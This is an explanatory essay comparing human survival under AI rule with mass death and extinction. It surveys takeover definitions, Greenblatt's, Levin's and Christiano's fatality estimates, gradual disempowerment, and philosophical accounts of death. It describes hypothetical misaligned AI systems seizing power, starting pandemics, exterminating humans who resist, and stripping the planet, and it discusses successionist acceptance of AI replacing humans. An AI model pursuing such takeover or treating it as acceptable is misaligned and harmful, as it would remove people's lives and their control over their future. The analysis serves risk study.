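# Human survival under AI rule compared with mass death: the moral difference and what it implies for accepting AI takeover

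## Human rule, survival under AI rule, and mass death

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may one day be able to run economies, armies and governments without human help. Some researchers fear that such systems would kill everyone. Others expect people to go on living, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems make every important decision. How much better survival under AI rule would be than extinction is a moral question, and the answer affects how much risk of losing control people should accept for AI's potential benefits.

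People discussing AI risk often use the word "doom" for both mass death and AI rule, which conflates who lives with who rules. Either outcome could happen without the other. A nuclear war could kill most of humanity and leave the survivors in charge of whatever they rebuild, while AI systems could take charge of the world without killing anyone.

| | Humans determine their own future | AI systems determine it |
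|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone lives | The world as it is, or a better one | People live on without influence |
| A large share of people die | A war or pandemic, then recovery under human rule | A takeover that kills a third of humanity and leaves the rest without power |
| Nobody lives | Impossible | Human extinction, with AI systems in possession of the world |

### Who rules

A misaligned AI is a system whose aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, unless humans knowingly and freely granted that power and the systems keep to the terms. For example, if a world assembly voted, with full understanding, to let AI systems govern for ten years, and the systems stepped down on schedule, that would not be a takeover. It would be a takeover if the systems had won the vote by deception or refused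 to leave.

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to determine its own future. It can happen suddenly or through gradual delegation, and it is permanent if humanity cannot regain that ability. The usual comparison is with chimpanzees, because humans decide how much forest chimpanzees have and whether anyone may hunt them. Some people treat chimpanzees kindly, but chimpanzees have no say in how they are treated.

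*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI could cause catastrophe, sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic means of getting it back. Ordinary reliance on machines falls well short of this, because someone who delegates a decision but can still challenge it, replace the system or change the rules keeps meaningful control. Permanence is harder to establish than loss of influence, since evidence that people have little influence now does not show that they could never recover it.

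### Who lives

Mass death is the death of a large share of living people, with or without extinction. Extinction is the death of every human being, leaving no human descendants. A catastrophe could kill billions and still fall far short of extinction. Human populations are scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain what would kill the last survivors.

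Philosophers have argued that the moral gap between the two is also wide. Derek Parfit made the case with a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom (2013) reproduced in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and extinction would prevent all the human history that could happen in that time.

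### Existential catastrophe

The term "existential catastrophe" covers both kinds of loss, which makes it useful but easy to misread. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 version refers to premature extinction and to potential "for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defined existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Potential here means what humanity could still achieve over its whole future.

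Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy that potential, but Ord names two others in which people survive. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or it might remain intact but locked into a terrible form with little or no value.

Bostrom's 2002 paper makes it easier to accept that people who are alive and well could have been through a catastrophe on a par with extinction, because he built the concept of existential catastrophe up from smaller cases. For a single person, he classed death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as "terminal" harms. For a people, he placed permanent enslavement beside genocide. All these harms radically reduce the victims' chance of living the sort of life they aspire to, whether or not the victims survive. An existential catastrophe is a harm of this sort to humankind as a whole.

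A flawed superintelligence (an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans) appears twice in Bostrom's list of disasters. The first entry is under "bangs", his name for sudden extinction, where his example is a machine that turns the whole solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem someone gave it. The second is under "shrieks", futures that realise only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. There the machine takes over and pursues its faulty goals, but the definition of a shriek doesn't require that everyone die. In the later paper, Bostrom writes more explicitly about survivors, saying that a small human population that barely survives in a wrecked ecosystem, while great technological powers go unused, would have suffered an existential catastrophe unless someone reversed the situation.

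Human disempowerment is not automatically an existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the claim that full disempowerment would be one a separate premise, the last of six in its argument. A reader could agree that AI systems will take control and still reject this premise, for instance because they expect the systems to use the world well. Carlsmith at first put the chance of an existential catastrophe from disempowerment by 2070 at about 5 per cent and later raised it above 10 per cent.

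Human extinction is not automatically an existential catastrophe either. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be dying out too early. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology. Ord similarly asks readers to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* If AI systems were such agents, humanity's potential, in this wide sense, could survive the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humans as the beings who shape the future, would welcome some futures of that kind. Bostrom warns, however, that machines without consciousness might build a rich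 and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy the wealth.

Two existential catastrophes can differ greatly in how bad they are, so the label cannot settle how mass death compares with marginalised survival, in which humans live on while AI systems run the world. Bostrom even allows that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial on balance because it prevents a worse one.

### Three levels, and the cases between them

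Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk online, ranks possible futures in the short essay *Levels of Doom*. "Eutopia", a good future without disempowerment, ranks highest, followed by disempowerment and then extinction.

Nesov's top level requires that biological humans have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings if they choose to, under their own direction and with no fixed ceiling on how much they can matter in the long run. People who prefer to stay as they are must keep a reasonable share of resources. A world in which AI systems looked after everyone but let humans grow only into "ornamental" roles would fall into the middle level, however pleasant it was. Many people would call that world good, and Nesov concedes that this boundary is the less clear of the two.

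Nesov keeps the levels apart because people otherwise argue past one another. Many people already feel both powerless and content, so disempowerment does not seem like doom to them, and the promise of something better does not move them. The confusion also affects arguments about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is prominent for warning about advanced AI, frames his case around the prediction that it will kill everyone. A critic may reply that AI systems would probably care about humans just enough to keep some of them alive. Nesov thinks many of Yudkowsky's arguments still hold, because they support the prediction that humans will lose control whether or not everyone dies. So for someone who considers disempowerment comparably bad, the critic has answered only part of the case.

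Three levels are too few for some purposes, and finer scales exist, including one with eleven steps. In one possible takeover, AI systems kill a third of the roughly eight billion people alive, more than two and a half billion, and leave the rest without power. Nesov's ordering puts this on the same level as a takeover in which nobody dies. Humanity could also go extinct without anyone being killed. A reader who commented on the essay recalled a poll about a future in which everyone now alive has a happy life and dies of old age, but no more children are born.

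Sienicki and Sienicki deal with mixtures by describing a future along three dimensions: biological survival, the capacity of civilisation, and meaningful human agency, which they score from 0 to 1. The takeover that kills a third would score near 0 on agency, well above extinction on survival, and anywhere on capacity, depending on what the AI systems preserved. The dimensions share no common unit, so they don't add up to a single measure of severity. An overall ranking requires a moral judgement about how many lives a given loss of agency is worth, and the classification leaves that judgement open.

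Writers also disagree about whether extinction is a form of disempowerment. Some philosophers say it is, because people who do not exist cannot determine their future. Sienicki and Sienicki list extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, although they allow that a broad notion of lost agency overlaps with extinction. The definition affects how forecasts should be read. Suppose a forecaster gives disempowerment a 20 per cent chance and extinction a 10 per cent chance. If disempowerment includes extinction, the chance that humans survive but are marginalised is 10 per cent. If the two are exclusive, that chance is 20 per cent and the total risk is 30 per cent. Comparing survival with death is clearer when "disempowerment" covers only outcomes with survivors.

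### Three pictures of marginalised survival

Marginalised survival can mean any number of people living at any level of comfort, and people's judgements about it depend heavily on which version they have in mind. Three versions cover much of the range.

In one scenario, AI systems kill almost everyone, or let them die, and keep a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, perhaps out of curiosity or in case they are useful later. Humanity is not extinct, but nearly everyone who was alive before the takeover is dead, and for them the outcome hardly differs from extinction.

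In another scenario, people live comfortably under light supervision. Billions have food, medicine, families, festivals and even local politics. AI systems control the rest of the planet's resources and everything beyond Earth, and they intervene only when people do something that could threaten that control, such as building a rival AI. Most people might go for years without noticing any interference.

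In the slow-loss scenario, firms, ministries and armies hand decisions to AI systems without anyone seizing power. They do so because the systems decide faster and better, and each step looks reasonable to the people who take it. Humans keep formal authority, and elections and parliaments continue, but humans lose effective influence until no institution can reverse the process. This still counts as an AI takeover under the definition above because people agreed to many small delegations but never knowingly agreed to their combined effect.

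### Two ways of counting what is lost

The difference in value between these outcomes, and between each of them and extinction, depends a good deal on whose losses count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist in any case. Killing eight billion people would then greatly harm each of them, but preventing later generations from existing would harm nobody. The remnant in a shelter therefore looks nearly as bad as extinction, and the comfortable population looks far better than either.

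On an impartial long-term view, all lives count equally no matter when they occur, so most of what is at stake lies in the far future. In Bostrom's deliberately cautious estimate, a billion people at a time for a billion years comes to at least 10^16 lives of normal length. The people alive today are less than a millionth of that number, so on this view the long-term future can matter more than whether they survive.

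The two views are less opposed than they first appear. Bostrom notes that mature technology might let people live for an extremely long time, and that how much life they could have would then depend on the resources they controlled. If people alive today could reach that point, losing control of the world's resources would be an enormous personal loss to them, which a person-affecting view would have to count.

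Robert Adams, whom Bostrom also quotes, starts from neither view. He grounds concern for the future in loyalty to a shared human project, which includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society, and the traditions that parents pass to their children. For Adams, the continuity of that project matters in itself, apart from how well people live at any given time. AI rule could break that continuity even if nobody died.

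## How likely humans are to survive an AI takeover

The comparison between marginalised survival and mass death matters in practice only if people would survive a takeover and stay alive afterwards. If AI systems that seized power would almost certainly kill everyone, takeover would nearly always mean extinction, and few decisions would depend on the difference. Forecasters disagree widely about how likely survival is. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so they base their percentages on their judgements of the arguments, and much of the disagreement is about whether a misaligned AI would care about humans even slightly.

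### Three ways to die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AI systems take effectively all power. In that scenario, he gives a chance of about 25 per cent to extinction, which he defines as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and he doubts that moderate changes to the figures should alter what anyone does.

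Greenblatt first considers an AI that has all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive. Everyone would then die, probably as a by-product of whatever the AI was building. An AI with some reason to spare people might still cause their deaths in three ways.

Humans might die in the takeover itself. An AI only somewhat stronger than its human opponents might start a pandemic to improve its odds of winning, or kill most people to hold power more safely. Failed attempts by other AI systems could also kill many people before any attempt succeeds. A far stronger AI would have less need for violence and might even benefit from human allies for a while. Leaving aside worlds where industrial expansion kills everyone anyway, Greenblatt guesses that takeover attempts would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

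Human coups usually kill a small share of a country's population, which partly persuaded Greenblatt that the figure should not be higher. One obvious weakness of the comparison is that people who seize a government usually want subjects who will work and pay taxes, while an AI with enough robots would need none. Greenblatt replies that coup leaders also avoid indiscriminate killing because it doesn't help them win, and that an AI would often be in the same position.

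Industrial expansion might kill people later. AI systems that wanted as much energy and material as possible could keep building until they boiled the oceans, or take the planet apart for its materials.

An AI might also want to kill people, or to change them so drastically that Greenblatt counts the change as death. Humans appear throughout the data AI systems learn from, so a system could come out of training with odd and specific preferences about them. It could also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. He gives this cause an 8 per cent chance of killing many people and a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone.

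### What it would cost to spare people

Industrial expansion contributes more to the risk of extinction than either of the other causes, and how much it contributes depends on the resources an AI would have to give up to keep people alive. An AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Any delay would put some resources permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that the AI systems would eventually control.

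Preserving the Earth would use more resources than keeping people in shelters, though probably less than a billionth of those resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth. The forms of survival that use the fewest resources are therefore far from a comfortable life under light supervision. An AI with a very slight preference for keeping people alive might destroy the biosphere and house the survivors indoors.

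Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar calculation in the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay in which Nate Soares argues that an indifferent AI would kill humanity. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that human societies would willingly spend much more than that on many aims, including the good treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods whose existence they doubt. He thinks preferences form in messy ways, and he knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify confidence that it won't care about humans at all.

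Greenblatt sees two sources for the slight motive that might be enough for an AI to keep humans alive. The AI might care a little about people for its own reasons, or someone else, such as an alien civilisation it met in space, might offer it something in exchange for keeping them alive. He also includes acausal trade, a proposed kind of bargain between agents who cannot communicate, in which each does its part because it predicts how the other will reason. He relies somewhat more on trade than on kindness, so readers who find such bargains far-fetched should expect more deaths than he does.

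He gives an 85 per cent chance that at least a slight motive exists, and a 20 per cent chance that something stops it from being enough. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly 70 per cent. There is also perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources. Such an AI would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20 per cent to 15. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly.

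After these adjustments, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people at 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. Expected deaths from this cause are around 30 per cent of the population. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, other large-scale deaths for about 7, and outcomes in which a smaller share of people die for about 7.

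### When a slight motive would fail

An AI that valued having resources now far more than having them later might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would usually have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

Competition looks like a more serious obstacle. If many AI systems were racing one another and could not agree on a truce, one that paused for even a few days to protect people might lose much of its share to its rivals, even though the delay would barely reduce the total available to all of them. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

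An AI might also want people to live but fail to arrange it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing small aims that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, but he doesn't rule out this failure.

His figures for the three causes are as follows.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
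| Industrial expansion | 15% | A large share of people die in a further 10% of cases |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | Many people die in a further 4% of cases |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | About 25% of people die on average, counting the extinction cases |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt estimates that around 35 per cent of people die from all causes together. Expected deaths are therefore

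0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached the 35 per cent, but his other figures give nearly the same result. Outside the extinction cases, expansion kills about 16 per cent of people, the takeover about 21 per cent, and an active wish to kill up to 4 per cent. The chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.96, or about 0.64, so roughly 36 per cent would die. The overall average of half combines futures in which everyone dies with futures in which nearly everyone lives, so half the population dying is not the typical outcome.

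The total depends heavily on the 85 per cent. One reader who replied to Greenblatt accepted the basic argument but put the chance of even slight care no higher than 10 to 15 per cent. With that figure, slight care would exist and be enough to save people only about one time in ten, and industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly all the other cases. Greenblatt also changed his estimate of the chance that an AI in power would kill more than 99 per cent of people. He first put it at 50 per cent, in the discussion beneath Soares's essay, and later cut it to about 20 per cent.

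Christiano's figures from 2023 imply a similar death rate. He gave a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that a takeover would kill most humans, which means that about half of takeovers would do so. The 22 per cent combined 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 per cent for takeover by systems that AI builds later. He gave another 9 per cent chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as more destructive wars, within ten years of powerful AI. He warned that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next, and asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

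### The case for extinction

Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their expectation in its title. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025) describes the book's core claim as that humans lose control of superhuman AI by default. Getting from loss of control to death requires a further step, which Soares gave on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

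Soares's essay argues that indifference to humans would be enough for an AI to kill them. The AI could burn living things for energy, and would do so as well as taking the Sun's far larger supply, because it would not need to choose between them. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A participant in the discussion disagreed with this last point, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

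Greenblatt agrees that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone, so he and Soares disagree mainly about how likely indifference is. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human aims.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans, but he expects it to reshape what it keeps. People who want to preserve the natural environment might still alter it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way would end up with a facsimile, which Soares doesn't count as survival. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree partly about how precisely an AI's slight concern for humans would have to match what people want for themselves.

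Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument that an AI would keep humans alive because doing so would take so few resources in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the book's online supplement. They accept that it would take few resources. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and eight billion people need about 100 watts each to live, or 800 gigawatts in all, which is trivial for anything able to harvest a star. But they deny that the AI would therefore spare the 800 gigawatts. It would do so only if it preferred living humans, or the consequences of keeping them, to everything else it could do with the power. Similarly, most people don't supply the nearest anthill with sugar, though they easily could.

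"Caring slightly" can mean two things. An AI might value living humans more than an empty planet but less than one more computer, and so choose the computer however rich it became. Or it might reserve a small share of whatever it has for humans, as a person might give away one per cent of their income. Greenblatt means the second, which he thinks is fairly natural, since even people with broadly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

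That example is persuasive when an AI can spare people just by leaving them alone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would have to do more. It would need to leave a gap that followed the Earth along its orbit, and to aim the collectors' waste heat so that it didn't overheat the planet. Looking after people would then be more like feeding the ants. But people usually feel a stronger duty not to destroy a home than to provide food, and the AI's own project would make the Earth uninhabitable. The human comparison therefore somewhat favours Greenblatt if AI systems acquire anything like human restraint, which Soares doubts.

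Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky claims that extinction is certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another part of the supplement, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" and compare their book's title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life and leave him paralysed, but nobody would add that to the warning. Soares has also said he doesn't argue with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. He has given such outcomes little thought because he considers them minor compared with the loss of everything else humanity might have done.

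### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, estimated that an AI takeover would, in expectation, kill about 89 per cent of people. He thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either relatively few people or almost everyone.

Part of his reasoning is that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For an AI to keep some people alive while letting billions die as collateral damage, its motive for sparing people would have to fall within a narrow range of strength. Levin also observes that defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

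Levin compares an AI takeover to an airliner accident. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of those that do kill, kill everyone on board, because only a narrow band of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. Similarly, he thinks only a narrow band of AI abilities and aims would kill about half of humanity. His last reason is that when present AI systems defy people, they are usually, he says, in a confused or malicious state, and a system in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

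Levin gives a 29 per cent chance to extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He gives 8 per cent to a superintelligence that kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to one that kills fewer than 1 per cent. He doesn't spell out how these lead to 89 per cent, but the figure follows if every takeover falls in the 29 or the 8 per cent, and if the 8 per cent lose half their people on average:

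(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89.

This reading makes the large assumption that none of the 63 per cent are takeovers, even though a takeover that left nearly everyone alive under light supervision would belong there. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 70 per cent.

Levin's argument about resistance also depends on people seeing the danger in time to resist. An AI that moved people into shelters before it damaged the planet might face much less opposition. His case against intermediate death tolls is stronger than his case for the 89 per cent figure.

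### Whether survival would last

People who survived a takeover would depend on systems they didn't control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how such dependence could become fatal even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they can't run without human work and thought. This protection is less visible than voting and consumer choice, which give people some deliberate control, and it would disappear if AI did the work better.

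The economic part of the argument begins with payment for labour, which makes up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending, which makes up about 70 per cent. If AI systems do the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms produce less for them. At first people might grow richer while their share of the economy shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment begins when people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable, and suppliers might stop maintaining infrastructure that only humans use. Entertainment could still be almost free, because producing it takes little more than cheap AI thinking.

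A government could step in, but its reasons for doing so would also weaken. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. A state that taxed AI profits and used machines as police would have little to fear from a strike, a mutiny or a revolt. If it also paid everyone's income, citizens who had lost their economic power over the state would depend on it for money.

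Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroyed its followers lost the people who spread it, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers. Terrible regimes of the past also relied on people, and eventually collapsed because they failed to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a society run by AI could fail to meet those needs and keep functioning.

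The final step, from powerlessness to death, is the least developed part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", but give no probability. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put an additional 50 per cent chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI and dying out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination. He placed most of that risk in the 2030s and expected the last survivors to die in the 2040s.

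Katja Grace (2026) thinks mass unemployment and extinction have the same cause, though many people regard extinction as science fiction and unemployment as a realistic worry. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, she reasons that more capable agents with different goals would leave humans less able to obtain resources and use them as they wish. Humans now gain influence through wages, investments, alliances, persuasion and politics. Losing only their jobs to AI would cause enormous upheaval but probably not extinction. Grace finds it implausible that the losses would stop there, because an AI good enough to make everyone unemployable would also be a better investor and political strategist.

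Grace allows that people could lose their jobs and survive if the AI cared about them in the right way, and that a single very capable AI could exterminate people who still had jobs. If her argument is right, people are more likely to lose power in general than to lose only their jobs. Whether they would then die depends on whether anyone with power wanted to keep them alive, which is also what Greenblatt and Soares disagree about.

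### Property and cheap support

People would not need wages if they owned the machines. In a fast-growing AI economy, even a modest shareholding might pay for a good life, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that investment income, redistribution or a universal basic income could support people during relative disempowerment. It is less clear whether the ownership would last. They cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who in 2018 raised the possibility that rapidly multiplying AI workers might price people out of necessities and leave them too weak to defend their property rights. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position.

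The aristocrats lost influence, but they didn't starve, and many of their families stayed rich for generations. Millidge's example is therefore much stronger evidence that owners will lose power than that they will die. Courts and officials also continued to recognise and protect the aristocrats' rights. Human shareholders would need AI systems to do the same for them, and the billions of people who own almost nothing would need support from the start.

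Greenblatt's argument about cost suggests that an AI economy could easily support humans. The larger the economy grew, the smaller the share needed to feed and house eight billion people, so scarcity alone would be a poor explanation for human extinction. But some AI or firm would have to be willing to provide that support. A single AI in secure control could spare people using a trivial share of its resources, while a firm that set land aside for humans in a fiercely competitive market might lose ground to firms that didn't. In that respect, a gradual loss of power to many competing systems could be more dangerous than a takeover by one system that cared slightly about humans. However, the AI systems that Kulveit and colleagues describe may each be doing what their users asked. Many would still work for human clients, so people could expect more help from them than from the misaligned AI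 in Greenblatt's estimate.

People might also prevent the slide into dependence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that worsens the danger and leave out the people who would notice it and organise against it. He compares the expectation of powerful AI to a rumour that a bank will fail, which can cause the failure even if it is false. Fear of losing control could likewise cause political upheaval well before AI systems could take control.

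Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect firms enriched by AI to use their money against it, and countries that hold back to fall behind their rivals. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the process would be as smooth as they describe, but a rougher process isn't necessarily safer. He expects major social conflict, and Critch lists armed conflict among the causes of extinction. While AI systems still needed human workers, soldiers and officials, those people could refuse to cooperate and perhaps stop a takeover. Once the systems could manage without them, the same resistance might give an AI the reason Levin describes for exterminating people.

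## The case that sparing people's lives makes a large moral difference

The simplest argument for ranking marginalised survival far above mass death is that mass death would deprive billions of people of many good years of life. A 35-year-old who survived an AI takeover might live forty comfortable years under AI rule, with a family, friends, good health and things she likes doing. She would lose those years if the AI killed her on the first day.

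### What death takes from people

In *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel defended what philosophers now call the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away the good things in the life they would otherwise have had. Keats, who died in his twenties, therefore lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82. Being dead isn't itself unpleasant, so Shakespeare is no worse off than Proust for having been dead longer.

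Nagel considers perception, desire, activity and thought the most basic goods in life. He thinks they make life worth living even for someone whose bad experiences outweigh the good ones. A person can have all of them without any say in how the world is run. Most people have almost no say now, and they still lose a great deal when they die.

The deprivation account also explains how survivors could suffer a serious loss without noticing it. Nagel imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, while a custodian satisfies his every wish. He doesn't mind, but the injury is a catastrophe for him, given what he was and could have been. People who were content under AI rule might likewise have lost something important. But people living under light supervision would keep the capacity for thought and activity that the injured man has mostly lost.

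Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a year without self-government is worth a fifth less than a year of life today. Forty years under AI rule would then be worth 32 present-day years, so AI rule would take the equivalent of 8 years from the 35-year-old, while death would take all 40. Whatever the right fraction is, AI rule would take less from her than death unless it removed all the value from her life.

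Keeping people biologically alive would not be enough. Nagel observes that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma that ends in death twenty years later. An AI that froze people and never woke them would give them no benefit, but if it revived them after three centuries, they might lose surprisingly little.

Jeff McMahan (1988) also explains the badness of death by the future goods it takes away, but he sees a difficulty with cases where the victim would soon have died of another cause anyway. An AI might start a pandemic to win control and then make the planet uninhabitable a month later. Considered alone, the pandemic would deprive its victims of only a month of life, even though the takeover as a whole would deprive them of decades. A fair comparison therefore has to compare whole futures.

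### Killing as a violation of rights

The years a person loses are only part of what is wrong with killing her. An 85-year-old with months to live would lose far less time than a 25-year-old, yet killing either is murder. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to provide organs for five others, even though this would save more years of life. A common explanation is that everyone has a right not to be killed, which limits what others may do to them even for a good cause.

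An AI that killed everyone would violate the right to life of eight billion people. One that took power and spared everyone would still violate their right to govern themselves, but killing is usually the graver wrong. A dictator who abolishes elections seriously wrongs his citizens, but he does something far worse if he then massacres them. Survivors can also receive some compensation and keep demanding the return of what they lost.

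The argument from rights depends on someone having a duty not to kill. If AI systems were not moral agents, the deaths they caused would be more like deaths in an earthquake, and the people who knowingly built dangerous systems would be responsible. The argument is also weaker if AI-run firms stop supplying food and people starve, because letting people die is often less wrong than killing them. The deprivation account applies equally in all these cases, since the victims lose the same years of life.

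Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She is a contractualist, so she judges an act, roughly, by whether it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause psychological trauma. She thinks only the last two are valid objections for a contractualist. An AI that kept everyone alive and comfortable would avoid most of the harm behind those two objections, although losing control of the world could itself be traumatic.

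### Counting only the people alive now

Nagel's remarks on birth support the person-affecting view that extinction is bad only because of the deaths, not because of the births it prevents. He says that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for him or for the world, but it was not a misfortune for the children he never had.

If eight billion people have an average of forty years left to live, extinction would take 320 billion years of life from them. The comparison of possible outcomes below uses the same illustrative fifth for the loss of self-government.

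| Outcome | Loss to people now alive, in billions of present-day years |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 320 |
| A few thousand people survive | Almost exactly 320 |
| A third die and the rest live without power | About 149 |
| Everyone lives without power | 64 |

Better medicine could make up for the last of these losses. Fifty years at four-fifths of their present value are worth as much as forty years at full value, so ten extra years of life would fully compensate the average survivor. An AI that was willing to support people might be able to develop such medicine with few resources. Under an AI that merely left them alone, people would age and fall ill as before. Survivors with better medicine might be better off than people are today, but they would still be worse off than people who had the same medicine and governed themselves.

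### Deaths from AI and deaths from delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view much further and asks when people now alive should want developers to launch superintelligence. He compares a launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

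His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07 per cent a year. They would then live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

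(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent is the risk at which the gamble breaks even on average lifespan, and most people would refuse anything like those odds. Bostrom notes that few would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore builds other models in which extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. But if the simple model uses the rate of decline he takes from health economics, the break-even risk falls only to about 93 per cent.

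Much depends on whether a person could benefit from 1,400 more years. Nagel thinks so, and says that death at 80 would be a tragedy if people normally lived for a thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him with Bernard Williams, who considered premature death a misfortune but thought it good that people are not immortal, because nobody could keep their present character through an endless life. McMahan's account of death gives weight to psychological connectedness, the ties of memory, intention and character between a person and her later self. If those ties fade over the centuries, she may lose much less by dying now than the number of years suggests.

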